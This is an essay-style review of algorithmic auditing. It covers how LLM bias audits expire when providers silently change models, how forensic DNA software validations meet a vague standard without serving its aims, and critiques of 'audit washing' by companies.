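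Some uses of AI call for a decision about rights, whatever an audit finds. Suppose face recognition software worked perfectly for every demographic group. Police could use it to identify everyone who attended a protest or visited an abortion clinic, and its accuracy would make the intrusion worse. Bandy argues that when an algorithm informs an already oppressive process, critics should focus on abolishing it, not on auditing and improving it.

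Measurements can still inform such decisions. A court that asks whether an intrusion is proportionate needs to know how well the system works and how large a problem it addresses. Amsterdam's Participation Council based its objection to the welfare-fraud model partly on an estimate that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. People can also audit a system without accepting it, and audits contributed to some of the abandonments that Johnson and colleagues studied. An audit becomes an obstacle when officials treat the flaw it measured as the only legitimate objection, because fixing that flaw then seems to end the argument.

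### Findings that expire

Many organisations rent a language model from a provider, which can change, replace or withdraw it. An audit describes how the model behaved on the day of the test, but an organisation may rely on the result for much longer. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) repeated the same audit over 13 months to test how well such results last.

Each model read a pitch from a start-up and decided whether to invest and how many euros to put in. Only the founder's profile varied. The name signalled the founder's gender and one of six origins, and the university was either elite, such as Harvard, or a less prestigious one in the same country. For each model and pitch, Facchini submitted 216 founder profiles 25 times each, making 5,400 requests. The tests took place in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026 and involved 248,400 requests to models from five providers.

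Of the four models in the first test, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name and through the same service a year later. Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and a hosting company had removed the DeepSeek model from the service Facchini had used. Facchini tested GPT-4.1 with the same dated version name and identical prompts each time. The table shows five of the nine effects in the audit, in standard deviations of the amount invested. A positive number means the model gave more money to the first group.

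| Comparison | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite and other universities | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Women and men | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French and white American names | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese and US universities | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British and US universities | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

If the model's behaviour had stayed the same, differences this large across all nine effects would have appeared between the first two tests only about once in 200 attempts (*p* = 0.005). But no single effect changed significantly under the strictest analysis, which counts the 36 founder names, rather than the thousands of requests, as independent observations. The pattern as a whole very probably changed, but Facchini can't say with confidence which parts did. The cause is also unknown. OpenAI may have changed how it ran the model or replaced it with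 another, and the 2025 responses did not record which model produced them.

The preference for elite universities persisted, appearing in all 16 runs with the original pitch and in 35 of 36 combinations when Facchini tested six models on six pitches. An auditor in 2025 would therefore have correctly predicted the direction of this preference a year later, but not its size. Facchini doesn't claim that the preference is unfair, since an investor might have a reason to consider education. The preference was useful for the study because it was large enough to track.

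The preference could also move to a different part of the decision. Among founders who received money, DeepSeek's older model gave those from elite universities €30,435 more on average, while its successor gave them only €9,403 more. An auditor who checked only these amounts would have reported an improvement, even though the gap in the share of founders who received any money had grown from 7 to 33 percentage points.

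Customers can't count on much warning before a model changes. Facchini reviewed six companies' documents and found no contract that guaranteed a stable model. OpenAI's policy promises six months' notice before it retires a model like GPT-4.1, but the company gave three. Mistral also gave three months instead of six. On 8 October 2026, Google announced that it was redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Suppose that in September a New York employer had commissioned an audit of a hiring tool built on the older model. Under the city's one-year rule, the employer might go on citing the result until the next September, although the tool had run on a different model for most of that time.

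Facchini proposes that providers identify the exact model in every response, and that organisations repeat an audit whenever the model changes. This would work well for announced replacements, but an unannounced change wouldn't trigger a new audit, so organisations would also need to test regularly. Facchini also suggests auditing whole classes of models. That could reveal a shared tendency, but an employer still wouldn't know how strong it was in the model it used. An organisation that runs a downloadable model on its own computers avoids unannounced changes, because it decides when to replace the model.

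The study covers one task, and it can't show how long its findings last because Facchini repeated each model's test only once, too few times to measure how much results normally vary. Between September and October 2026, for example, the elite-university effect in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88, which could be a lasting change or ordinary variation. Facchini also developed the main hypotheses after collecting the data from the first two tests, so those results need confirmation.

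### Meeting a vague standard

US forensic laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to analyse DNA from crime scenes, especially mixtures of several people's DNA. The software calculates a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the DNA results are if a suspect's DNA is in the sample with how probable they are if it isn't. A ratio of 1,000 means that the results are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect's DNA is in the sample. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading products, say laboratories have used it in more than 690,000 criminal cases worldwide.

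Before using the software in real cases, a laboratory has to validate it by testing it on samples whose contributors are known. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) treats these validations as audits. It compares five validation reports on STRmix from four laboratories with ASB 018, a standard that a board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published in 2020. The standard is meant to help laboratories find out which kinds of sample the software can analyse reliably.

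All five validations could count as compliant if the reader interpreted the standard permissively. Yet they fell well short of its aims:

| Aim of the standard | What its wording requires | What laboratories did |
|---|---|---|
| Test the software as analysts use it | An evaluation of the settings analysts enter | Two used the true number of people in each mixture, which an analyst would have to estimate |
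| Judge results against criteria set in advance | Studies that "address" accuracy and similar qualities | They called results "high" or "expected" without setting a limit |
| Test enough samples | "Sufficient" studies | One tested the consistency of repeated runs on a single four-person sample |
| Set limits on use | No explicit requirement to state them | None used the failures it observed to rule out any type of sample |

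Testing with the true number of contributors can make the software look more reliable than it is. In one New York City validation, analysts underestimated the number of people in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and the software wrongly excluded some real contributors in such cases. The validation report also said that a trained analyst would notice and correct certain errors, but the laboratory hadn't tested this.

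A system can't fail an audit if nobody has defined what counts as failing. In the Maryland laboratory's tests, the software's false positive rate reached 1.3% and its false negative rate reached 16%, yet the laboratory concluded that it had performed "as expected". If the laboratory had set a maximum false positive rate of 1% for each type of sample, it would have had to restrict the software or explain why it had not.

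The evidence comes from one product and five reports, although Jin and colleagues estimate that about 100 US validation reports exist. Only Maryland's report claims to follow the standard, and three of the others are older than the standard. A stricter reader might have found some of the reports non-compliant. Two of the researchers often testify as experts in cases that involve this software, so they know the practice well but may be more critical than most. Still, the older validations could pass, which suggests that laboratories could comply without changing what they did.

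This matters in court, where judges may consider whether a method follows recognised standards when deciding whether a jury should hear the evidence. In *United States v. Anderson*, the court treated compliance with such standards as a reason to admit the software's results. But validation can also protect defendants. In two other federal cases, *Ortiz* and *Johnston*, courts excluded results because the samples were outside the range that the laboratory had validated, which they could do only because that range was known.

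Jin and colleagues recommend that standards specify who must do each task, the minimum amount of testing, and any steps that later requirements depend on. For example, a laboratory could still choose its own error limit but would have to state it before testing. They also want defence lawyers to help write the standards, because laboratories stand to benefit from flexible wording.

Brundage and colleagues warn that companies can learn to meet fixed criteria without serving their purpose, and that audits have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud. They recommend that auditors combine standard evidence requirements with professional judgement, and either test much more deeply for deception or state openly that the audit doesn't cover it.

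Many AI auditors have no settled standard. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed work on auditing how the parts of an AI system function together, and found more than 28 approaches to assessing 33 qualities. Over half of the documents did not specify the auditor's role. But about two-thirds of the documents were concepts or proposals, so these figures reflect the research more than they reflect audits of real products.

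Technical choices that a report doesn't reveal can also mislead readers. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) re-examined their own audit of five safety benchmarks, which used two language models. They found that hidden software details could produce an audit's conclusion, and none of their results passed all six of their checks. The case study is small, but it suggests that auditors should publish their code as well as their scores.

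### How audits can create unearned trust

In a German Marshall Fund paper on audit washing, Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu warn that a poor audit can do more harm than no audit by giving false assurance. One of their examples is a privacy assessment that Google submitted to the US Federal Trade Commission. Such assessments measure a company against its own goals. Google's assessment suggested perfect compliance, although courts ruled against the company several times in the same period, including in cases that suggested it had broken federal wiretapping law.

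A company can also gain credit from an honest audit. In 2018 Facebook, under pressure from Congress and civil-rights groups, commissioned an audit of its effects on civil rights. The auditors' severe final report, in 2020, called the company's decisions to leave up certain posts by President Donald Trump "significant setbacks for civil rights". Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, promised to adopt more of the recommendations but not all, and no outside body could require more. Goodman and Tréhu treat this as a failure of enforcement, though one of the auditors, Laura Murphy, later defended the audit, saying it had produced important, tangible results.

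Concern about the popularity of audits is older than modern AI. Power (1999), in *The Audit Society*, described an explosion of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, from hospitals to teaching, and traced it to political demands for accountability and control. The London School of Economics, where Power is a professor of accounting, summarises the change as an expansion from neutral examination of evidence into a form of governance (LSE). Maltby (2007), in *There is no such thing as audit society*, disputes the thesis. Power's account doesn't show that AI audits are useless, but it may help to explain why lawmakers like them, since it is easier to agree that someone should check a system than to agree on what the system may do.

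The AI Now Institute makes a similar criticism of AI audits, arguing that they leave the work of finding harms to researchers and affected communities, who have far fewer resources than the companies that cause the harms. It also argues that audits entrench the industry's power. Companies such as Microsoft and Google publish their own auditing tools, which lets them shape what counts as a proper audit. They can then treat audits as a routine business expense, while legislators neglect firmer measures such as outright bans.

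The first objection fits much of the evidence. Volunteers, students and small non-profits carried out many of the audits that exposed problems, often without payment or legal protection. The second objection is harder to establish. The Institute shows that companies prefer voluntary checks. In 2022, for example, a representative of the US Chamber of Commerce told Congress it was premature to adopt prescriptive rules. But this preference doesn't show that legislators would have passed stricter laws if nobody had proposed audits. Some audits have helped campaigners win such laws, and the Institute itself calls external audits like Gender Shades pivotal to advocacy.

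The Institute also sees more promise in narrow inspections by regulators, such as the Australian competition authority's examination of the travel site Trivago's algorithms. The authority asked whether the company had broken a particular law, and could consider other evidence alongside the technical findings. The Institute would like companies to disclose how they make decisions about their algorithms, since this could reveal commercial motives that a test of outputs would miss.

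Even a weak audit can leave records that others use better than the auditor did. The Institute acknowledges that regulators can use the paperwork from EU data-protection assessments to monitor companies. Researchers used New York's published reports to expose audits based on invented data. Facebook's audit had already documented several of the shortcomings that the whistleblower Frances Haugen's disclosures brought back to public attention in 2021, so the company couldn't plausibly claim it hadn't been warned.

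Such records are useful only if they contain enough detail to check and someone has time to read them. A certificate marked only "passed" gives a critic nothing to check. The researchers' long search for New York's reports supports the Institute's complaint about who does the work. Such searches also cause delay, and if researchers discover next year that an audit was worthless, a person whom the tool rejected this year may already have lost the job.
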